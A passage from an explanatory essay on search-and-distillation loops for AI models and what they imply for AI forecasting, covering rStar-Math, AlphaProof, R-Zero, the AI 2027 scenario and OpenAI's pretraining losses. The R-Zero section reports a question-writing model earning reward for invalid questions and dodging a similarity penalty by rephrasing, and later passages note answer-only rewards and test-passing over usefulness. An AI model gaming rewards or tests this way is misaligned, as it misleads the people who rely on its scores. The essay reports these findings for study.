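The participants also discussed how strict the check should be. If OpenAI had required a complete formal proof from the start, the model would rarely have succeeded and would have had little to learn from. One reply proposed accepting any route to the right answer at first and raising the standard later. Another participant said that in a test on the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, o1 got nearly every answer right but its proofs were wrong. If so, its training probably rewarded final answers rather than proofs.

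The participant who asked about feedback suspected that people were writing the problems and answers. In that case, the models could not progress far beyond the hardest problems people can grade.

### What each round needs

In the formula from the first section, each round adds $c\,g_n$ to the model's strength, where $g_n$ is what search adds and $c$ is the share the student keeps. For the gains to continue, four things have to hold in every round:

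- Search finds better answers than the policy gives by itself.
- The verifier can tell good answers from bad ones.
- The student absorbs enough of what the search found.
- New problems keep coming that the model solves sometimes but not always.

Distillation can undermine the next round's search, because search compares different attempts and gains little from a policy that always makes the same one. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning made language models more accurate at playing games but left almost no variety in their moves. Training on several equally good moves for each position preserved some variety. Yue, Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with reinforcement learning in mathematics. After training, the model solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 256 attempts.

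Distillation from a fixed teacher has no new search in each round. If the teacher's strength is $T$, the student can only close the remaining gap:

$$s_{n+1} = s_n + c\,(T - s_n)$$

Suppose the student starts at 1,000 Elo, the teacher stays at 1,500 and $c$ is 0.8. The student reaches 1,400, then 1,480, then 1,496, and never passes 1,500. In expert iteration, the improved student becomes part of the next teacher, whose strength is $s_n + g_n$. If search always adds 100 points, the student gains 80 points every round.

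A student can outperform a fixed teacher's single attempts if the teacher generates many solutions and the student trains only on the correct ones. Sampling and checking solutions this way is a simple form of search. But repeating it with the same teacher and problems adds little, because the teacher hasn't improved.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts. With 64 attempts, it solves 96% of such problems at least once, which looks like excellent material for the next round. But the verifier still has to identify the correct attempts. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the share of accepted answers that are right is

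$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $p = 5\%$ and $f = 2\%$, the share of accepted examples that are correct is $0.05 / (0.05 + 0.019)$, or about 72%. So more than a quarter of the new training examples are wrong, even though the verifier rejects 98% of wrong answers.

| Success per attempt | Problems solved within 64 attempts | Accepted answers that are right, if $f$ = 2% | The same, if $f$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
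| 50% | 100% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 96% | 72% | 98% |
| 1% | 47% | 34% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 5% | 50% |

In the last row, where $f$ is 2%, the verifier accepts at least one answer on 74% of the problems, but the model has solved only 6% of them. Researchers who counted accepted answers would think the loop was going well.

As the model masters the easier problems, the remaining ones are those it rarely solves. A verifier good enough for the first round may therefore be too unreliable by the fifth. To keep 72% of accepted answers correct when the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the verifier could accept only about one in 2,600 wrong answers, compared with one in 50 before.

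Some wrong examples do little harm. Li, Cao and colleagues found that a student improved almost as much from traces with wrong final answers as from correct ones. But that student learned once, from a separate teacher, whereas in a loop the model that learned from the wrong answers also produces the next round's training data. The calculation also treats the verifier's mistakes as independent. In practice, the verifier may accept the same wrong answer every time, and training then makes that answer more common.

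### Four rounds of rStar-Math

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, repeated search and distillation for four rounds on 747,000 maths problems with known answers. Their policy, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote each step of a solution in words and in Python code. The search dropped any step whose code failed to run and gave higher scores to steps that more often led to the right final answer. The researchers then trained the policy on the two best solutions to each problem. They also trained a second model to tell good steps from bad ones, and it guided the search from the third round on.

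| Round | Model that ran the search | Training problems solved | MATH-500, new policy alone | MATH-500, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 236B | 60% | 69.6% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 7B policy from round 1 | 67% | 73.6% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 7B policy from round 2 | 78% | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 7B policy from round 3 | 90% | 78.4% | 89.4% |

The policy scored 58.8% on MATH-500 before the first round. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 3.3% after the first round to 26.7% after the fourth. With search, the largest gain came in round 2, when the step-scoring model first became reliable. The full system then gained only 0.4 points in round 3 and 2.4 in round 4. In round 4, the researchers also searched much longer on unsolved problems, so some of that round's gain came from extra computation.

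Search still added 11 points to the policy's score in rounds 3 and 4, so there were still improvements to distill. Guan and colleagues stopped after round 4 because they had run out of good problems. They checked 20 of the problems that remained unsolved and found that 19 had wrong answers on file. Some of the problems counted as solved may also have had wrong answers on file, which a search could match by chance given enough attempts.

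Guan and colleagues say they achieved their result without distillation from superior models, but a model more than 30 times larger produced the first-round solutions, and GPT-4 wrote some of the problems. The three other small models in the paper were trained by ordinary distillation on the 7B model's fourth-round solutions and never ran the loop themselves.

In round 3, the 7B policy overtook its first teacher, the 236B model, on MATH-500, by 75.8% to 75.3%, and on AIME 2024, by one problem. It never caught up on GSM8K or the AMC 2023 competition. The policy's later gains came from its own searches, checked against known answers, and could not have come from copying the 236B model.

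### AlphaProof and a reliable verifier

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. Lean doesn't accept false proofs, so in the worked example $f$ would be zero and every accepted answer would be right, even if the model rarely succeeded.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof learned. Its 3-billion-parameter network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps written by people. The network suggests the next step and estimates how much work remains, and a search like AlphaZero's tries out the suggestions. The network then trains on the proofs the search finds.

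A game of Go always starts from the same empty board, but a system that proves theorems needs a supply of statements. For AlphaProof, a language model translated about a million ordinary maths problems into 80 million Lean statements. Many problems had several translations, and some translations were wrong. Wrong translations were still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. People didn't need to check the statements or their answers.

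AlphaProof's solve rates on unseen problems rose throughout its main training, which took about 80,000 days of computation on Google's TPU chips. It also needed less search to reach a given solve rate. The final version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) using 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that rate even with far more search, so training had done more than let the system get the same results with less search.

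AlphaProof runs the loop again for each of the hardest problems. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on those before returning to the original. The variants provide problems near the limit of AlphaProof's ability that it can still solve often enough to learn from.

| Computation per problem | Past IMO problems, except geometry | Putnam problems |
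|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

A perfect verifier evidently doesn't guarantee equal progress in every subject. At the 2024 IMO, this method solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of training on each, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. Combinatorics was also its weakest subject on past IMO problems, where it solved 20.3%, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory.

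Competition problems also use a fixed set of mathematical ideas. Hubert and colleagues say that research mathematics also requires new concepts, and a proof checker provides no signal about which concepts are worth inventing.

### Models that write their own questions

Several groups have tried to run the loop without collecting any problems for the model to solve. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model writes short programming tasks and then tries to solve them. The tasks are to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check the answers. In SPIRAL (2025), a model plays competitive games against itself, and the rules determine the winner.

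R-Zero, also from 2025, uses no outside checks. One copy of a model writes maths questions, and another answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct. The question writer gets the highest reward when half of the answers match the most common one, because such questions should be hard but solvable.

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 42.6% on seven maths benchmarks before this training. They also tested their own version of R-Zero, which keeps a record of past questions and penalises new ones that require similar reasoning to past ones.

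| Method | What decides whether an answer is right | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Running the code | 46.4% |
| SPIRAL | Rules of the game | 47.0% |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 49.1% |
| R-Diverse, 3 rounds | Majority vote | 50.7% |
| R-Diverse, 5 rounds | Majority vote | 52.6% |

R-Zero and R-Diverse did best despite having the weakest verifier, but they also trained directly on maths questions. Absolute Zero trained on code and SPIRAL on games, so their gains of about four points had to carry over to maths.

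R-Zero's gains did not last when Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran it for ten rounds on the same base model in *Questioning the Questions*. The average maths score rose from 46.2% to 49.1% in the third round, then fell to 34.6% in the tenth. They found three causes of the decline.

Many of the questions were invalid, for example because they left out a condition or contradicted themselves. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made this worse, and only 27.6% of the questions in the fifth round's training data were valid. The filter keeps questions on which the model's answers partly disagree, and a question with no correct answer tends to produce disagreement. The question writer can therefore earn a high reward for an invalid question.

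The questions also became repetitive. By the fifth round, three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but the question-writing model could avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same problem. In one sample, R-Zero's method split the most common type into 22 separate groups.

Finally, the majority vote became unreliable. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the vote selects the wrong answer, and training on that answer makes the model give it more often. By the tenth round, the majority answer was right on only 2.1% of the valid questions.

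To test whether invalid questions did harm, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repair the 507 invalid questions in a training set of 1,273. The model being trained scored 49.9% with the repaired set and 46.5% with the original.

The paper's own method, R-Quest, first teaches the model to recognise invalid questions. It also compares each new question with eight others and gives no reward if any of them poses the same kind of problem. R-Quest prevented the collapse, staying above R-Zero's best score in all ten rounds and reaching 51.9% in the last. But it had already reached 51.6% within the first five rounds, so the next five added only 0.3 points.

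R-Quest also relied on a stronger model at the start, when GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples of valid and invalid questions. Even in the tenth round, the majority answer was right on only 54.7% of valid questions.

Reported gains also depend on how researchers score the original model. Li, He and colleagues report that R-Diverse gained 10 points over Qwen3-4B-Base. When Li, Huang and colleagues tested R-Diverse on the same seven benchmarks, it gained 3.7 points, mostly because they measured a higher score for Qwen3-4B-Base.

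Other projects also suggest that a shortage of new material can stop the loop from producing stronger models. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model learned to answer questions about satellite images without human labels. Its test accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, when the gains had almost stopped. In a separate experiment, accuracy kept rising as the researchers repeatedly doubled the pool of training data.

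*Dr. Zero* (2026) trained models to search for information on questions they had written themselves. The second round brought average gains of 4.9% and 1.6% for its two model sizes, but later results varied with size.

Some methods add a small amount of outside information. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts with some labelled problems and has the model label harder ones. Over three rounds, its labels became more accurate as the problems became harder. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the question writer a few human examples and mixes human problems into the training. The same paper describes SPICE, which draws questions and answers from a large collection of documents. With these methods, the model no longer learns from nothing, but it can check itself against the outside material.

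### What theory proves about absorption

Experiments can show that a network absorbed a slow procedure, but not under what conditions it should be able to. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) formally define this absorption and prove that it works in one simple case.

Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, and let $P(h_\theta)$ be a slower procedure that runs the network many times, such as a search or a reasoning trace. New weights $\theta'$ internalise the procedure if

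$$h_{\theta'}(x) = P(h_\theta)(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

and the new network takes less time. Tsilivis and colleagues offer AlphaGo Zero as an example, because its training tries to make the network match its own search. The network never fully met the definition, since search still added more than 2,000 Elo points at the end. A looser version of the definition requires only that the two have nearly the same average error on a given range of inputs.

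The proof concerns hidden parity. The network sees a row of random bits and must predict whether an odd number of certain bits are 1, without being told which bits matter. If 12 of 25 bits matter, there are 5,200,300 possible sets. A network that has found 11 of the 12 still predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so ordinary training gives it almost no sign that it is getting closer.

Intermediate steps make the problem much easier. Suppose the input is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the first, third and fourth bits count. The written steps give the parity after each of these bits: 1, then 0, then 1. Training has two stages:

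1. The network sees all the correct steps and learns to produce each one from the step before it and one further bit.
2. The researchers remove the steps one at a time from the beginning, as Deng and colleagues did for multiplication. Each removal requires the network to include one more bit in its direct calculation.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their network learns to compute the parity directly and correctly for every input. The time and number of examples needed grow only as a power of the number of bits. Learning the parity from answers alone is believed to require far more computation when the answers contain errors.

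The theorem assumes a one-layer network with a simplified form of attention. A fixed part of the network already computes whether a sum is odd or even, so the network only has to learn which bits to add. The theorem also assumes that the training data contains the correct intermediate steps, which someone could write only if they already knew which bits matter.

The proof is about $c$, the share of a procedure that the student keeps, in a case where the student keeps all of it. It doesn't show whether gains compound over repeated rounds of search and distillation, because no search has to discover the steps, and another round can't improve a network that can already compute the parity.

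The researchers' experiments with ordinary transformers were less successful. The networks had to track a running total that resets to zero at a set number, like the hours on a clock. With 15 to 25 steps, they failed to learn the task from answers alone but learned it when the training data included written steps. Gradually removing the written steps often produced a network that answered directly and correctly, sometimes one with a single layer. But as the researchers removed more steps, accuracy fell on sequences drawn differently from the training data.

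That weakness matters for repeated search and distillation because each round is supposed to move the model on to problems unlike the last ones. Training on a mixture of long, short and missing traces may help. A model trained this way could answer directly or write out every step. When it wrote out every step, it handled unfamiliar sequences better than a model trained with steps gradually removed.

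## What can a forecaster conclude from distilled models?

Models that run on a home computer will probably match today's best AI models on standard benchmarks in about a year. The cost of long reasoning slows the spread of new abilities, but the price of a given result has been falling fast. Small distilled models don't prove that frontier AI needs little computation, because their teachers needed computation too. Progress has sped up, but there is little evidence that distillation is the reason, which weakens the boldest forecast, that search and distillation will make progress faster and faster.

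### From the frontier to a gaming card

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared the best models with those that fit on one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500. The models that fit on the card were as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Longterm Wiki, which reproduces the figures, gives a lag of 7 months on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, 6 on an index of several tests, and 12 on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two replies. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

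Those figures are from 2025. Epoch AI's newer measurements cover open-weight models (those anyone can download) of every size. From January to May 2026, the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

The lag looks longer on less familiar tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for hacking and related security tasks, and at about 7 months for questions about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The lag for home users is at least this long, because the models that fit on a gaming card are open models and can't be ahead of the best open model of any size.

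There is less evidence on long tasks. In 2026, Kopiczko and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student that fixed 28% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek's R1 had fixed 49% in January 2025. The two models used different supporting software, and a larger student might do much better, since the card has room for about 40 billion parameters. Still, the result suggests that small models lag by more than a year on this kind of work.

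For obscure facts, there may be no fixed lag after which small models match large ones. If the trends Bojie Li measured continued, a 40-billion-parameter model would start about 26 points behind a 1.6-trillion-parameter model and take 24 years to catch up. The 24-year estimate is unreliable because the improvement at a fixed size is barely different from zero. A forecaster therefore can't assume that next year's small model will match this year's large one at a job that depends on remembering a great deal.

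Distillation is only one reason the lag is short. Longterm Wiki also lists larger training runs for open models and better graphics cards. The previous generation of cards could hold about 28 billion parameters.

### Will expensive answers slow things down?

When OpenAI announced o3, running it at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle on ARC-AGI, a test of visual reasoning. Kidd (2025), in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, argued that costs like this would delay the effects of powerful AI. The essayist Holden Karnofsky had warned that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If each copy costs a thousand times more to run than Karnofsky assumed, those computers could run only several hundred thousand.

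Kidd saw a second benefit in small models that need very long reasoning. Such a model is easy to steal, because there is less to copy, but a terrorist group couldn't afford to run it much. If distillation also shortens the reasoning, that protection is lost because the stolen model is cheap to run.

The length of the delay is easy to estimate. If an answer costs $K$ times what people would pay for it, and the price falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the wait in years is

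$$t = \frac{\log K}{\log r}$$

Kidd put the fall in prices at about tenfold a year. A thousandfold excess would then last three years.

On ARC-AGI the price has fallen faster than that. In December 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. It estimated that o3's score of 88% a year earlier had cost about $4,500 per puzzle, some 390 times as much. At that rate, the cost would fall a thousandfold in 14 months. ARC-AGI is a famous test that companies try hard to do well on, so the cost of other work has probably fallen more slowly. The figures also don't show how much of the fall came from distillation rather than better training, shorter reasoning and cheaper computing.

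The price of a given ability can fall even as the price of the newest abilities rises. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued in several essays that much of the recent progress came from letting models reason for longer, and that some AI agents now cost close to as much per hour as a person. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A commenter there suggests checking this by comparing the doubling time of costs with the doubling time of the length of tasks that models can complete.

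Suppose the tasks a model can handle double in length every six months, while the cost of completing one doubles every four months. After a year, the model handles tasks four times as long at eight times the cost, so each hour of work costs twice as much. If the two doubling times are equal, the hourly cost stays the same, and the cost per task rises only because the tasks are longer.

Ord also pointed out in 2025 that a company can use this computation for training instead of for serving customers. A lab could privately run a model's expensive reasoning and train the next model on the results, as Gwern described in reply to Kidd. High running costs would then keep a new ability from the public without slowing the lab much.

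A shortage of computers could also stop prices from falling. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Even if distillation cuts the computation per answer tenfold, a company with more customers than it can serve has little reason to pass on the whole saving.

A forecast should give two dates, one for when some model can first do a task at any price and another for when using a model costs less than paying a person. Kidd's argument is about the gap between them. Distillation can shorten that gap, but we can't use it to predict the first date.

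### Counting the teacher

Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 7B student took about as much computation as a university group could afford. But the student depended on much larger training runs, so its fine-tuning doesn't show that strong reasoning takes little computation or that large companies waste most of their money. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained the base network for R1 on 14.8 trillion. The rough estimates below of the computation used in the main steps assume 6 operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each generated token.

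| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Writing the 800,000 training samples | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Fine-tuning the 7B student | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Pretraining the student's base model | 8 × 10²³ |
| Pretraining the teacher's base model | 3 × 10²⁴ |

The fine-tuning accounts for about one part in 9,000 of the total. The table omits R1's reinforcement learning, the failed experiments at both companies and the samples that DeepSeek threw away.

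To estimate how many groups could make another student from R1, a forecaster needs only the costs in the top two rows, because the teacher and the base model already exist and anyone can download them. Estimating what it takes to reach R1's level for the first time requires the last row too. We can't infer the cost of training a model better than R1 from how cheaply students can be made, however many there are.

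European regulators have to decide what computation to count toward a model's total. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, companies should count the computation they spend on generating synthetic training data. Including that computation, shown in the first row of the table, raises the 7B student's total by about 0.04%. The total would rise substantially only if the rule also counted the teacher's own training, which would make it about five times as large.

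R1 has many students, so adding all of the compute used to build R1 to each student's total would count the same computation repeatedly. Dividing that compute among the students wouldn't work either, since new ones keep appearing.

Chinese companies' open models are often cited as proof that frontier models can be built with fewer chips. In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If those exchanges mattered much to training, Anthropic paid part of the cost of the Chinese models when it developed Claude.

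It is hard to say how much the exchanges mattered. The count comes from Anthropic, which competes with these companies, and it doesn't measure what the students learned. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became good at competition problems through reinforcement learning, without traces from a reasoning teacher. That makes complete dependence on American models unlikely, at least for this kind of mathematics. A steady lag of a few months doesn't show whether a company is copying its rivals or repeating their research independently, because either could produce that lag.

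Training does need less computation over time, for reasons that don't depend on small student models. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the best public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient.

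Together these come to a factor of 44 in six years, less than a doubling each year and well below Epoch AI's estimate. But Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations and tested only pretraining. The importance of data fits Karpathy's idea that small models could be much better if their training data were well prepared. In this experiment, though, the improvement came from collecting public text more broadly and filtering it better, so it doesn't show that a larger model has to write the data.

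### *AI 2027* and the loop

The best-known forecast that relies on repeated search and distillation is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, whose models gradually take over its research. In early 2027, thousands of automated researchers find a better way for models to learn from solutions to hard tasks that take a lot of computation to find. OpenBrain lets many copies of a model think for a long time, trains a new model to reach the same results faster, and repeats the process. *AI 2027* calls this iterated distillation and amplification, after Christiano's proposal, and cites AlphaGo as an early example.

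The scenario doesn't assume that this works with today's methods. Self-improvement had brought only small gains outside areas with clear answers, and it takes off because the models have become good at judging less clear-cut things, such as the quality of a finished piece of work. So the forecast depends on a better verifier. Without one, scores can fall, as R-Zero's did when its majority votes became unreliable. R-Zero's models were small, and a frontier model may be a far better judge, but the *AI 2027* forecast requires that to be true over many rounds and on open-ended research.

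Faster coding also doesn't speed up research by the same amount in the scenario. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its third model, which writes excellent code very quickly, but the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, because experiments still take time and computers.

Much of the criticism was about the forecast's mathematics rather than distillation. A physicist who writes under the name titotal objected to a curve in which each doubling of the length of task that AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, infinitely many doublings take

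$$T + 0.9\,T + 0.81\,T + \dots = 10\,T$$

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity in 45 months, and the starting ability makes little difference. Much of the result therefore came from an assumption about acceleration, when it should have come from evidence.

In December 2025 the authors published a new model, which predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one did, mainly because they now expected less help from AI before that point. METR's *Notes* list a simplified version from February 2026, with eight adjustable parameters, which predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research in about 2032.

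By November 2026 some of the evidence pointed the other way. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had found that research at Anthropic accelerated over the previous year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, and as moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He treats these as separate questions. AI can make researchers much faster without that speedup leading to further speedups.

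The difference depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. Suppose a gain of 1 unit lets AI do more research, which brings a further gain of $r$ units, then $r^2$, and so on. The total gain is 2 units if $r$ is 0.5 and 10 units if $r$ is 0.9. The process keeps going without more computers or people only if $r$ is at least 1.

It is also unclear how much of the acceleration came from AI. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, METR credits AI with 80% of it. Tadepalli thinks the right figure is below 50%, because faster researchers give a company good reason to buy more computers for their experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

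$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the computation available for research. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast. Doubling both makes it twice as fast. An outsider who saw only the doubled speed and the new AI tools might credit the tools with all of it.

Another possibility is that each company sped up only once, as the blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on the ECI in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's made a similar change in late 2025. If AI had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. Anthropic may simply have started using large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI.

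Epoch AI also found that progress accelerated on three of the four measures it examined when reasoning models arrived. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained their models much for such conditions.

Growth that changes pace once and then stays steady is compatible with repeated distillation, since each round could add the same amount. If each round made the next one more productive, growth would keep accelerating. None of this evidence separates the effect of distillation from the effects of reinforcement learning, better tools and larger budgets.

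### OpenAI's pretraining losses

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI released on November 22, 2026, provides unusually direct evidence about the pace of progress. It reports the pretraining losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had reinforcement learning. A lower loss means that the model predicts unseen text better. OpenAI measured the loss on part of its own code.

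The table combines figures from overfeed.news's *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The third column converts each loss $L$ into $e^{-L}$, roughly the probability the model gave to a typical token. The last column gives Anthropic's version of the ECI. The loss for the unreleased model comes from 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

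| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37.2% | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| Unreleased model | 0.732 | 48.1% | – |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's later range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

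The change is surprising because ordinary scaling laws imply the opposite. In the formula Busbridge and colleagues used, the loss approaches a floor as model size and data grow, so each further increase brings a smaller improvement.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), an outside commenter, suggests that the steep line is partly OpenAI catching up with its own earlier trend. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. By then OpenAI had also acquired far more computers than its earlier models used. Fixing the pretraining problem would have let it apply the delayed research and the unused computers almost at once. This explanation does not involve distillation.

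Anthropic's record offers some support. Kaplan (2026) published the losses of Anthropic's models on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks these losses also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's hardly moved. The two companies use different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

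Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could come from how the company measured it. The test text is a small sample of code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), tested whether using code matters by comparing results for open models on web text, code and a mixture of other material. The choice of text made little difference, though OpenAI's models might behave differently.

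Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss continues to fall from 0.732 at 0.156 a year, it would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. That extrapolation is based on a few models spanning less than a year. If the fall came mostly from a backlog of delayed research, it should slow once the backlog is used up.

The record is also a poor test of the loop. Distillation after pretraining, as with DeepSeek's student models, doesn't change the base model's loss. If OpenAI added its reasoning models' solutions to the pretraining text, that could lower the loss, but the curve would look the same as if a better architecture or more computers had lowered it.

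### Why size and a single score mislead

Parameter count is no longer a fair guide to what a model can do, as it was when companies trained models of similar sizes in similar ways. Two distilled models from DeepSeek, almost the same size and released four months apart, differ by 30 points on AIME 2024. A mixture-of-experts model such as R1 also has eighteen times as many parameters in total as it uses for each token, so a forecaster who knows only one of the two numbers can badly misjudge how many facts the model stores or how much it costs to run.

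Pretraining loss has the advantage of reflecting data and training as well as size, but it doesn't capture what happens after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their capability scores are 22 points apart, and GPT-4.5 scores 12 points below o3 despite having a lower loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI's losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of its progress in those years came after pretraining. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra reasoning text, which may be why the capability indices show no break like the recent one in OpenAI's losses.

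Ivanov measured how much models improve for reasons other than lower pretraining loss, using 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The base model's loss and the release date together explained 90% of the variation in their ECI scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of that improvement came from something other than better pretraining. Distillation of reasoning may account for a large part of that half, but the analysis doesn't separate it from reinforcement learning or longer answers.

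Benchmark scores usually don't account for the compute used to achieve them. DeepSeek's 7B student needs 64 attempts to beat a single attempt by R1 on AIME. METR also found that open-source maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, so a student trained to pass those tests could improve its score much more than its usefulness. The lag behind the frontier was also twice as long on LMArena as on the combined index, so a forecast based on one would be off by six months on the other.

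A better forecast would use how a model's success rate changes with spending, measured on tasks written after its training data ends. If distillation has built long reasoning into the model, it should reach the same success rates for less money. If distillation has taught the model to solve new problems, its success rate at the highest spending should also rise.
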